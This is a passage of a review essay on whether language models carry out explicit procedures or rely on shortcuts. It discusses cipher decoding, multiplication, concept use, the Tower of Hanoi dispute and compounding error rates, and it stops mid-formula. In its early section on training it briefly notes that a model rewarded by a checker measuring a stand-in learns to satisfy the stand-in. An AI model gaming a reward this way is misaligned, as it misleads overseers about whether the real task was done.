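# Heuristics and explicit procedures in language models, and the reliability of multi-step tasks

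## What it means to follow a procedure

People increasingly use large language models for work with many steps, such as reviewing documents or writing software, and much of this work comes with explicit rules. A model can often restate a rule correctly and then fail to apply it, or apply it for a while and then stop applying it as the task grows longer. Researchers disagree about how serious this weakness is and what causes it. Part of the disagreement is about what it would mean for a model to follow a rule.

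### How training shapes a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. The model is a neural network, made of many simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, the network processes a vast amount of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and so may well follow a question with more questions.

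Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Some models also learn to write intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call these reasoning models or thinking models.

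An ordinary program with the line "include the paper if its score is at least 0.7" makes that comparison every time it runs, because the comparison is part of the program. No stage of training writes such a rule into a language model. The model receives the same sentence as text, and its response depends on weights that training adjusted on other examples. Training rewards outputs, and different internal computations can produce the same output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, warns that if the checking program measures a stand-in for the goal, the model will learn to satisfy the stand-in. But where carrying out the rule is the most dependable way to earn the reward, training may well produce a model that carries it out.

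### A task taken apart

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have taken part in trials of melatonin for jet lag. She gives a model 200 papers and tells it to include only papers that are at least 70% likely to be relevant, take the number of participants from each included paper, and add up the numbers. Suppose 60 papers meet the cut-off.

Her instructions are a procedure, meaning an explicit sequence of steps or an explicit rule that fixes the right output for every input it covers. Applying the 70% cut-off takes an estimate and then a comparison. Only the estimate calls for judgement, and two careful readers could put the same abstract at 65% and 75%. A model that puts a paper at 65% and includes it anyway has broken the rule, even if the paper turns out to be useful.

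*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning, or deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, or carrying them out. Here the researcher has done the planning. If she had only asked how many people took part in such trials, the model would also have had to plan, and it might have planned badly, for example by not checking whether two papers describe the same trial. Reading 48 participants as 84 is a failure of execution. Either kind of failure gives a wrong total, so she cannot tell from the total alone which one occurred.

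The task is also chained, meaning that steps use the results of earlier steps. The model extracts numbers only from papers it has included, and each addition starts from the previous subtotal. If it wrongly includes a paper near the start, the final total will be wrong even when every later step is right. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues measure step accuracy, the share of single steps done correctly given the model's state before each step, so adding 40 correctly to a wrong subtotal counts as a correct step.

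A heuristic is a shortcut that gives the right output on familiar inputs without carrying out the procedure. An obvious one here is to include any paper that contains both of the query's terms, "melatonin" and "jet lag". If 55 of the 60 papers that belong contain both terms, and so do 5 of the other 140, the shortcut agrees with the rule on 190 of the 200 papers. It misses a trial that uses the phrase "circadian disruption after transmeridian flights" instead of "jet lag", and it includes a study of night-shift nurses that mentions jet lag only in its introduction. A colleague who checked 20 of the papers at random would find no mistake about a third of the time. The number of included papers would still be 60, because the five wrongly included papers offset the five missing ones, but the total number of participants would almost certainly be wrong.

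Some models do judge relevance partly by matching words. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, found that models tended to label a non-relevant passage as relevant when it contained the query's words. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested this by adding one sentence to passages that both human assessors and the model had judged non-relevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", the added sentence only presented "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words grouped together. One small open model, Gemma-3-4B, raised its relevance labels about as much as it did for a sentence that answered the query. Another, Qwen-3-8B, mostly kept the passage at non-relevant. Models also differ in how readily they label documents relevant overall. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found that some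 models labelled Wikipedia articles relevant too readily, while larger, more modern ones did not do so readily enough. Word matching therefore seems to be specific to particular models, and the evidence does not show that language models in general judge relevance this way.

Correct answers cannot by themselves distinguish a rule from a shortcut. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, explain why with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57. The answer 125 fits all their past sums, but so does 5, if by "plus" they have always meant "quus", a function that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. No finite record of sums rules out every function like this. Barman and colleagues infer that a high score, even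 on new examples, does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. But the puzzle applies equally to people, so it does not show that models lack rules either. It does support choosing test cases on which the rule and the likely shortcuts give different answers.

### Four tests of understanding

Critics often say that models lack a "first-principles understanding" of what they do. This claim is testable if such understanding means a grasp of a task's rule that lets a model state the rule, apply it to unfamiliar cases, change its decisions correctly when the rule changes, and keep to it over many repetitions. In the screening task, a model with this understanding would explain what the 70% cut-off requires and recognise the trial that never uses the words "jet lag". If the researcher raised the cut-off to 80%, the model would drop the papers it had put between 70% and 80% and change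 no other decisions. It would also judge the 190th paper by the same rule as the tenth.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025 could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example of it. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given, compared with half for random guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an alternating rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

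Unfamiliar inputs can likewise lead a model that states the right rule to a wrong result. Barman and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-32B turn word problems into formulas and then apply its own formulas to new numbers. It wrote the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It answered 181 of those 191 correctly with ordinary quantities, but only 90 when the quantities lay far outside the usual range. Some of that drop probably reflects difficulty with large multiplications rather than a poor grasp of the formula. In another experiment, whose results are harder to explain away, they gave the model a digit-by-digit rule for addition and asked it to write out every intermediate state. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but wrote out a correct run of the rule for only 24 of those 90, so a correct sum did not show that the model had followed the rule as given. Correct sums fell to 39% at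 35 digits, although the rule was the same.

Another way to check whether a model follows a rule is to change the rule and see whether the verdicts change. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave open models cases to judge against regulations in 20 areas, then deleted the regulation, swapped in one from another area, or turned "must" into "must not". The general-purpose models were 90–92% accurate with the proper regulation in place. Across all five models, deleting it changed only about 5% of verdicts, swapping it about 8%, and negating it 7%. Sadhu and colleagues attribute much of this result to easy cases, whose facts gave away the verdict with or without a regulation. In the cases where deletion turned a right verdict into a wrong one, they found that the models followed the text closely. A fair test of the screening task likewise needs papers near the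 cut-off, because raising it to 80% should change nothing for a paper at 95%.

All four tests concern behaviour, and a model that passed them all might still not understand anything in the philosophical sense. The best-known argument for that possibility, published by John Searle in 1980, is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions for handling Chinese symbols. By following the book, he answers written questions so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of it. Many philosophers reject the argument. It also doesn't address the question here, which is whether language models follow the procedure at all, because Searle's man follows his perfectly. By contrast, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding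 in Large Language Models*, argue that research on the computations inside models makes it increasingly hard to maintain that they merely imitate understanding. They propose several tiers of understanding instead of a yes-or-no answer, and add that models differ from people in running several unlike mechanisms side by side.

### How errors add up

Even a model that nearly always takes the right step can fail at a long task. Let p be its step accuracy. If that accuracy is the same at every step, if errors are independent of one another, and if the model never corrects a mistake, then it gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps right with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length of task the model can complete at that rate:

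n = ln(s) / ln(p)

A task of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, at p = 0.99, and about 90% at p = 0.999. The probability of success falls to 50% at about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and about 693 steps for p = 0.999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete tasks about ten times longer with the same probability of success, because ln(p) is close to −(1 − p) when errors are rare.

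The screening task has about 320 steps: 200 decisions, 60 extractions and 60 additions. With 99% accuracy per step, the model would get the right total 4% of the time, and with 99.9% it would do so 73% of the time. To get the right total nine times in ten, it could make only about one error in 3,000 steps.

People have drawn opposite lessons from this arithmetic. In a 2023 debate, the computer scientist Yann LeCun started from similar assumptions and concluded, in the title of a slide, that "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that once step accuracy is high, a gain too small to notice on a short test can multiply the length of task a model completes.

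Both lessons depend on the formula's assumptions, each of which can fail. The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant, so that the 190th paper is no harder for the model than the tenth, but Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy drifted downwards over long runs. It also assumes that errors are independent. If a model misreads the cut-off in one run out of a hundred, gets every step of that run wrong, and makes no mistakes in the other 99, its step accuracy is 99%. It then completes 99% of its 100-step tasks, where the formula predicts 37%. A model may also catch its own mistakes by rereading its list of included papers before adding up, but noticing a mistake does not always lead to fixing it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a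 deviation but no response removed the error. Since all of these runs had failed, they cannot show how often correction succeeds. Finally, the formula counts any error as failure, although a researcher who needs only a rough total could accept a few errors.

A plot of success against task length is not enough to show whether the assumptions hold. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task could explain such a plot. In 2026 he concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a typical curve is compatible with a constant, falling or rising risk, because the tasks on it also differ in difficulty. Other evidence is needed to distinguish these possibilities, such as repeated runs of the same task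 and records of single steps.

There are three main explanations for why models fail to follow rules they can state. The first is that models learn shortcuts that imitate procedures, and make errors where the shortcut and the rule give different answers. The second is that models have learned the procedure but make mistakes in carrying it out, so the main risk is the length of the task. The third is that training can produce real algorithms, which would mean that today's failures result from incomplete training. All three can be true of the same model on different tasks. They differ on whether errors are concentrated on unfamiliar inputs or late in long runs, whether a model that goes wrong has made a single mistake or stopped following the rule, and whether further training removes the failures or only moves them to harder cases.

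## The view that models learn shortcuts instead of procedures

If models learn shortcuts, they should do well on inputs that resemble their training data and badly on the rest. Researchers who hold this view have mostly looked for that pattern and have often found it. But much of their best-known evidence comes from models from 2023 and 2024, and some of the failures have since shrunk or disappeared.

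### The argument from the training objective

Language models are trained mostly on next-word prediction, or autoregression, so they may rely on what text usually looks like even in tasks where this is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Embers of Autoregression*, using simple tasks such as counting, sorting and decoding.

Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The reader decodes a message by moving each letter back the same number of places. The procedure doesn't depend on what the message means.

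McCoy and colleagues used a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which people in online forums use to hide spoilers, and varied how likely the decoded sentence was in English. The likely sentences came from a news site, for example "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The researchers made the unlikely ones by swapping in improbable words and then shuffling the word order, which produced sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones.

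Bayes' rule explains both why the likelihood of the sentence should not matter and why it does. Decoding amounts to finding the most probable output given the input, which is the output with the largest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is the probability of seeing this coded message if the output were the original sentence. The second is how probable the output is as a piece of text. Only one sentence can produce a given coded message at a given shift, so the first factor is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, and the second factor doesn't affect which answer is most probable. But a model that has learned the cipher only roughly will give some wrong answers a small positive value for the first factor. For example, if the right answer contains the word "chanted", the model might put the first factor at 0.95 for that sentence and at 0.01 for the same sentence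 with "changed". If the version with "changed" is 500 times more probable as English, the model will rate the wrong answer about five times as probable as the right one.

GPT-4 made this error when it decoded a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons" as one about names that "were changed for security reasons". McCoy and colleagues report this in the journal version of their paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), which covers five models. They also tested all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 scored 50% or more on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, and below 3% on all the others. Shifts of 12 and 13 are equally difficult for anyone who follows the procedure, but GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." with a shift of 13 and answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse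 yet." when the same sentence had a shift of 12.

The same pattern appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 did reasonably well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, which suggests that its errors on the ciphers did not arise because it processes tokens instead of letters.

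These results are strong evidence that GPT-4 did not use a general procedure to decode ciphers when it answered directly, but they don't show that it couldn't. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others. When they prompted GPT-4 to work step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, although likely sentences and common shifts remained easier. The five models also did not all behave alike. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had a more general method, though it too did best with a shift of 13.

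McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the experiments on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had largely closed and reappeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder. For instance, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview again did worse at sorting the list in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

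When McCoy and colleagues asked o1-preview for acronyms, it scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second, but it wrote far more reasoning text for the second-letter version. They take this as a sign that the rarer task was harder for the model. One would also expect longer reasoning if the model carries out the procedure and checks its work more often when the task is unfamiliar. If it had relied on a shortcut, it would have produced wrong answers instead of longer reasoning.

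Some later tests still show a bias toward familiar text. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode the nonsense phrase "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It explained the rule correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe", replacing the first nonsense word with an English one. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its own task instructions. On ciphers, this raised accuracy most at the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. If so, part of the weakness at rare shifts was difficulty working out the procedure, not following it.

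Two of the researchers behind the cipher experiments, R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths, have since co-written *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), which puts the results in a more favourable context. It argues that modern networks show many of the abilities once thought to require explicit rules. Griffiths and colleagues accept that the statistics of training data can still interfere with systematic reasoning. But they point out that people are also influenced by what they expect, and that both people and models judge logical arguments worse when the conclusions conflict with what they know about the world. A person decoding a cipher might well read "chanted" as "changed". It is much less likely that someone who could decode a shift of 13 would be unable to decode a shift of 12, but McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so the comparison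 is a guess.

Models have therefore remained biased towards likely text through several changes in how developers train them, but they no longer fail almost completely on rare tasks. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of 2026, so they do not establish how large the bias is today.

### The argument from composition

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training examples but badly to cases outside that range. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he described a small network trained to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which all end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly, but when given an odd number, it still produced 0 as the last digit. A person who saw the same examples would conclude that the rule was to repeat the input, but training had never adjusted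 the network's weights to produce a 1 in the last place, because no example required it.

Marcus has also applied the argument to language models, and he treated *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study of reasoning models on puzzles, as further support. The argument is hard to test on language models because they learn from so much text that outsiders can rarely tell which tasks lie outside their training range. Outsiders may therefore mistake memory for generalisation, or attribute a failure to unfamiliarity when it has another cause.

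Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, partly got round this problem by training a model further on a range of problems that they chose themselves. They studied multiplication, logic puzzles and selecting numbers from a list. To measure how much work each problem takes, they drew it as a computation graph, a diagram in which each point is a value and arrows run from it to the values calculated from it. For 7 × 49, multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the final digit is 3 and the carry is 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry gives 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. The depth of the problem is the length of the longest chain of arrows. Multiplying longer numbers produces deeper and wider graphs, although the rules for each step stay the same.

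Without extra training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers, covering nearly every problem up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on new problems within that size, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. They also trained GPT-3 on solutions with every intermediate step written out. It was again almost perfect within the training range, but it failed entirely on problems whose computation graphs were deeper or wider than those in training.

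Some small networks start to generalise long after they have memorised their training examples, which researchers call grokking. To see whether GPT-3 would do this, Dziri and colleagues kept training it on questions and answers for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000. Its performance on larger problems did not improve.

Their explanation is that the models match fragments of computations they saw in training. For each test problem, they counted how often its partial calculations appeared in the training data. These calculations appeared much more often for problems the models got right than for those they got wrong. The models also learned patterns that give part of the answer without the full calculation. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get that digit right without performing the whole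 multiplication.

The fragment count is a correlation that fragment matching could explain, but a model learning the real procedure would also do better on the parts it had practised most. The models' written steps are stronger evidence of shortcuts. Among their correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size absent from their training, 82.3% had at least one mistake in the steps. Those answers evidently did not come from the steps as written, which also happened in Barman and colleagues' addition test.

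Another result fits the shortcut view less well. Dziri and colleagues sorted wrong values into those caused by a wrong calculation and those caused by a correct calculation on a wrong earlier value. The second kind was usually more common. They conclude that models had memorised single steps and could not combine them. But a model that knew the procedure and occasionally made an early mistake would produce the same pattern of errors.

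The paper also contains a mathematical argument that long computations are bound to fail. Let ε be the chance that a step turns a right result into a wrong one, and let c be the greatest chance that a step turns a wrong result back into a right one. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c

As n grows, the upper limit on this probability approaches c / (c + ε). With an error rate ε of 1% and a recovery rate c of 0.1%, a model would eventually be right at most 9% of the time. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε because they are considering recovery by luck. A model that rereads its work and repairs mistakes could have a much larger c. If c were 9%, the upper limit would be 90%. So the argument applies to models that do not check their work, and it gives no evidence about whether the errors come from shortcuts or from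 slips.

The experiments are partly dated because they used GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to imitate examples. None of these models had been trained with reinforcement learning to find correct answers by whatever steps worked. Griffiths and colleagues report that other researchers have since found ways to make networks handle inputs longer than those in training much better, including changes to how a network represents position. They add that people also fail on long inputs, such as sentences with several nested clauses, and that psychologists usually attribute this to limits of memory rather than ignorance of grammar.

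The argument still offers a real instance of Kripke's puzzle about addition. GPT-3's near-perfect score on new problems would have convinced most observers that it had learned to multiply, and only its failures on larger problems showed that it had not. Marcus's general claim is harder to assess. If developers keep widening the training range, a model can become reliable on most of the tasks people give it without ever generalising in the way he has in mind, though it would still be liable to fail on a newly invented procedure.

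### The gap between stating a rule and applying it

Mancoridis and colleagues describe a different problem, in which models define a concept correctly and then misuse it. They argue that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one well-chosen question will expose the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, they can pass the exam and still lack the concept. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend. A longer exam that required several correct classifications along with the definition was only a modestly better predictor of later performance.

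A model might misuse a concept because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or because it has no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether the text was an example. They scored disagreement from 0, for perfect consistency, to 1, for consistency no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 0.04 and 0.03, so not all language models contradict themselves severely. Training to reason probably does not explain the whole difference, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, an ordinary chat model, scored 0.09.

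Consistency did not ensure correct use of concepts. Even after defining a concept correctly, DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the time when it had to produce an example and 52% when it had to edit one. It seems to have been consistent about examples that were wrong.

One objection is that people also fail to apply concepts they can define. Many can define iambic pentameter and still write a line that doesn't scan. Mancoridis and colleagues reply by printing failures that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would commit. Some of these are convincing, but the researchers did not give the same tasks to people who had passed the definition test. The study therefore shows that these models often failed to use concepts they could define, but it doesn't measure how much more often they failed than people would, which the claim of an inhuman kind of misunderstanding requires.

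In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) calls the gap between explaining a procedure and carrying it out "computational split-brain syndrome". The paper opens with two models that said 9.11 was larger than 9.9, though both could explain perfectly how to compare decimals. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, used the same pair of numbers as a worked example in its explanation and got it right. Zhang argues that such failures follow from the way language models are built, for three connected reasons. First, a model's representation of a number mixes together all the contexts in which the number appears, so "9.11" is associated with the September 11 attacks. Second, the layers that produce the answer store patterns instead of calculating. Third, training treats an explanation of a method and a use of it as separate pieces of text to predict, so nothing links the two.

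Zhang tested parts of this account, mainly on LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023. After "9.11 is a", the model's likely next words included "day" and "tragedy", and after "9.9 is a", they included "number" and "decimal". This supports the point about mixed associations, but the prompt didn't indicate that the subject was arithmetic, so the test doesn't show whether the model could have used the numerical meaning if the context had made it clear.

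To support the central claim, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an explanation of the method, as an equation and as a short word problem with its result. The model's internal representations of the explanations clustered separately from those of the equations and word problems. Zhang takes this as evidence of separate pathways for explaining and doing. However, a sentence that begins "To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts" differs from "56 × 76 = 4256" in wording, length and purpose, so one would expect a model to represent them differently whatever mechanism it used. Zhang also did not test whether altering the separation changed the model's errors, which would be necessary to show that the separation causes them.

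The theoretical part is weaker still. Zhang says that multiplication lies outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, and infers that a model cannot multiply exactly in a single pass. But multiplication of whole numbers is in TC⁰, so this limit doesn't rule that out. Whether training produces a circuit that multiplies is a separate question, which researchers study by looking inside models. Zhang also cites a proof that writing out intermediate steps greatly extends what a model can compute, and restricts the analysis to models that don't use such steps or outside tools. The paper predicts that reasoning models will show the same split but leaves the test to future work. It describes a real failure clearly, but supports its proposed cause mostly with argument.

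The failure has not gone away. Barman and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a simple method for checking whether every number in a list is positive: assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew longer. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) describes text games in which a model has to work out a hidden rule. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B often named the right item when asked directly but then failed to act on the rule over several turns. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gap was about 27 percentage points on tasks that required a sequence of actions. Researchers call the general pattern the "knowing-doing gap". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors tend to appear where a model has to update a variable in an algorithm that it wrote correctly.

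*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative test on current models, using invented rules that no model could have met in training. Each task has a goal, such as rewriting a draft notification, and three alternative rules for reaching it, many of them deliberately odd. An agent that acts from habit can satisfy at most one of the three. With the rule written out, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 82% of the computer tasks and GPT-6 Astra 76%. Without it, no model completed more than 8%. The strongest models also applied the rules in applications with a different layout and style. It is hard to see how familiar patterns alone could produce these results, so a strong form of the shortcut view, that models never apply a new rule as a rule, looks wrong for the best models of 2026.

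A weaker form of this view still holds for other models. When the study demonstrated the rule in a video, the weaker agents lost most of their success if the situation differed from the one shown. They had apparently copied what they saw without learning the rule behind it.

Even the best models were unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded under all three rules on only 38% of the computer tasks. Three independent attempts with a 76% chance each would all succeed only 44% of the time, so most of the drop from 76% to 38% can be explained without habit. Habit may still explain part of it, because some tasks are harder than others, which should make failures cluster and push the expected figure above 44%. GPT-6 Astra also answered 98% of questions about the rules for robot tasks correctly but completed only 20% of those tasks. The rule may not have been the obstacle, since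 moving objects with a simulated robot arm is difficult in itself.

The computer tasks avoid that complication. Liu and colleagues graded them by how much work they required, independently of the rule. The easy tasks involve applying a rule to several items in one application, while the hard ones make the rule one part of a job that runs across several applications. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 89% on the easy tasks to 51% on the hard ones, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 97% to about 60%. The rules were equally new to the models in the easy and hard tasks. If shortcuts were the main problem, unfamiliar rules should have caused trouble even in the easy tasks, but both models mostly succeeded on those and failed more often when there was more work to do.

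## The view that models know the procedure but slip in carrying it out

If a model does worse when a task has more steps, even though the rule is no less familiar, it may know the rule but make mistakes in applying it. This explanation became prominent in 2025, during a dispute over why reasoning models failed at long puzzles.

### The dispute over puzzles

The dispute began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can grow longer while their rules stay the same, and used a program to check every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks take at least 127 and eight take at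 least 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each did worse as the puzzles grew, until its accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could go wrong as early as the fourth move of an 11-move solution. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, though they were well under their output limit.

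Shojaee and colleagues then put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Carrying out an algorithm should take much less computation than discovering one, so the researchers took this as evidence that the models have trouble following logical steps. It also suggests that planning was not the obstacle, because a model that couldn't find the method should have improved when given one. The checkers puzzle gave the same result, but the algorithm supplied for it was a search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. Such a search can take many more steps than the solution itself, so this result is weaker evidence about execution.

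Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens has no room to list the moves for more than 12 or 13 disks. At least one model had written in its answer that it was stopping to keep the list short. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a three-person boat, yet Shojaee and colleagues had tested such cases and scored the models' answers as failures. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

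Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs from a later version of their paper. Output limits explain much less. Lawsen acknowledges that the models collapsed well before they reached the output limit, and suggests that they stopped early. Stopping early would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found near the start. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so of 1,023. Lawsen ran only a few trials of asking for a program instead, and the models may have memorised one, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. The result still fits the idea that a model can know a procedure but fail to carry it out, because a computer carries out the steps of a program.

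Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid the output limit, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently at the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it did far better than the Apple results would suggest, moving 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. That puzzle is long but easy, because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The hardest version had only five pairs and a three-person boat, which leaves very few ways to succeed.

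Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the Tower of Hanoi failures partly reflect a limit on the models' reasoning. Their test rules out output length as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out slips, because eight disks take 255 correct moves whether the model writes them in one answer or fifty.

Two of the original findings therefore survive. Reasoning models from 2025 failed at moderately long versions of the Tower of Hanoi for reasons other than output length, and giving them the algorithm did not help. Other models may fail in the same way. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, also describes a sharp collapse once the Tower of Hanoi becomes long enough. However, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a language-model system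 that split the work into tiny pieces solved a version of over a million moves without error.

### A thousand moves without a mistake

A model's accuracy can collapse on longer puzzles before it reaches the limit of its understanding, because each additional move is another chance for error. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right, with independent errors and no corrections, has about a 36% chance of a perfect run (0.999¹⁰²³).

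Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. At 99.5% accuracy per move, a model would solve 53% of seven-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles, 8% of nine-disk puzzles and fewer than 1% of ten-disk puzzles. On a graph, its ability would seem to collapse around eight disks, even though its accuracy per move stayed the same.

This simple account doesn't fit all of the Apple results. If the first error comes around move 100 on average, accuracy is about 99% per move. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved 73% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but it solved nearly all of them. It also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got past move 100 with ten. So it must have been less accurate per move on larger puzzles. This may be because it wrote less reasoning for each move, or because it had seen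 smaller puzzles more often in training, as the shortcut view would predict.

Randomness in choosing words does not, alone, explain the errors either. A model normally picks each token partly at random, but when Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness turned off, its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. If the errors were slips, they came from the model's internal calculations.

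Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose how that could happen. At each step of a task like addition, the model has to attend to a few relevant tokens, such as the two digits it is adding, and ignore the rest. Raju and Netrapalli assume that it does this slightly imprecisely, that the imprecision builds up with the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task, c, and on two numbers that they fit to the data. One is a noise rate, r. The other is roughly the number of ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When that number is 2, their formula reduces to

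accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

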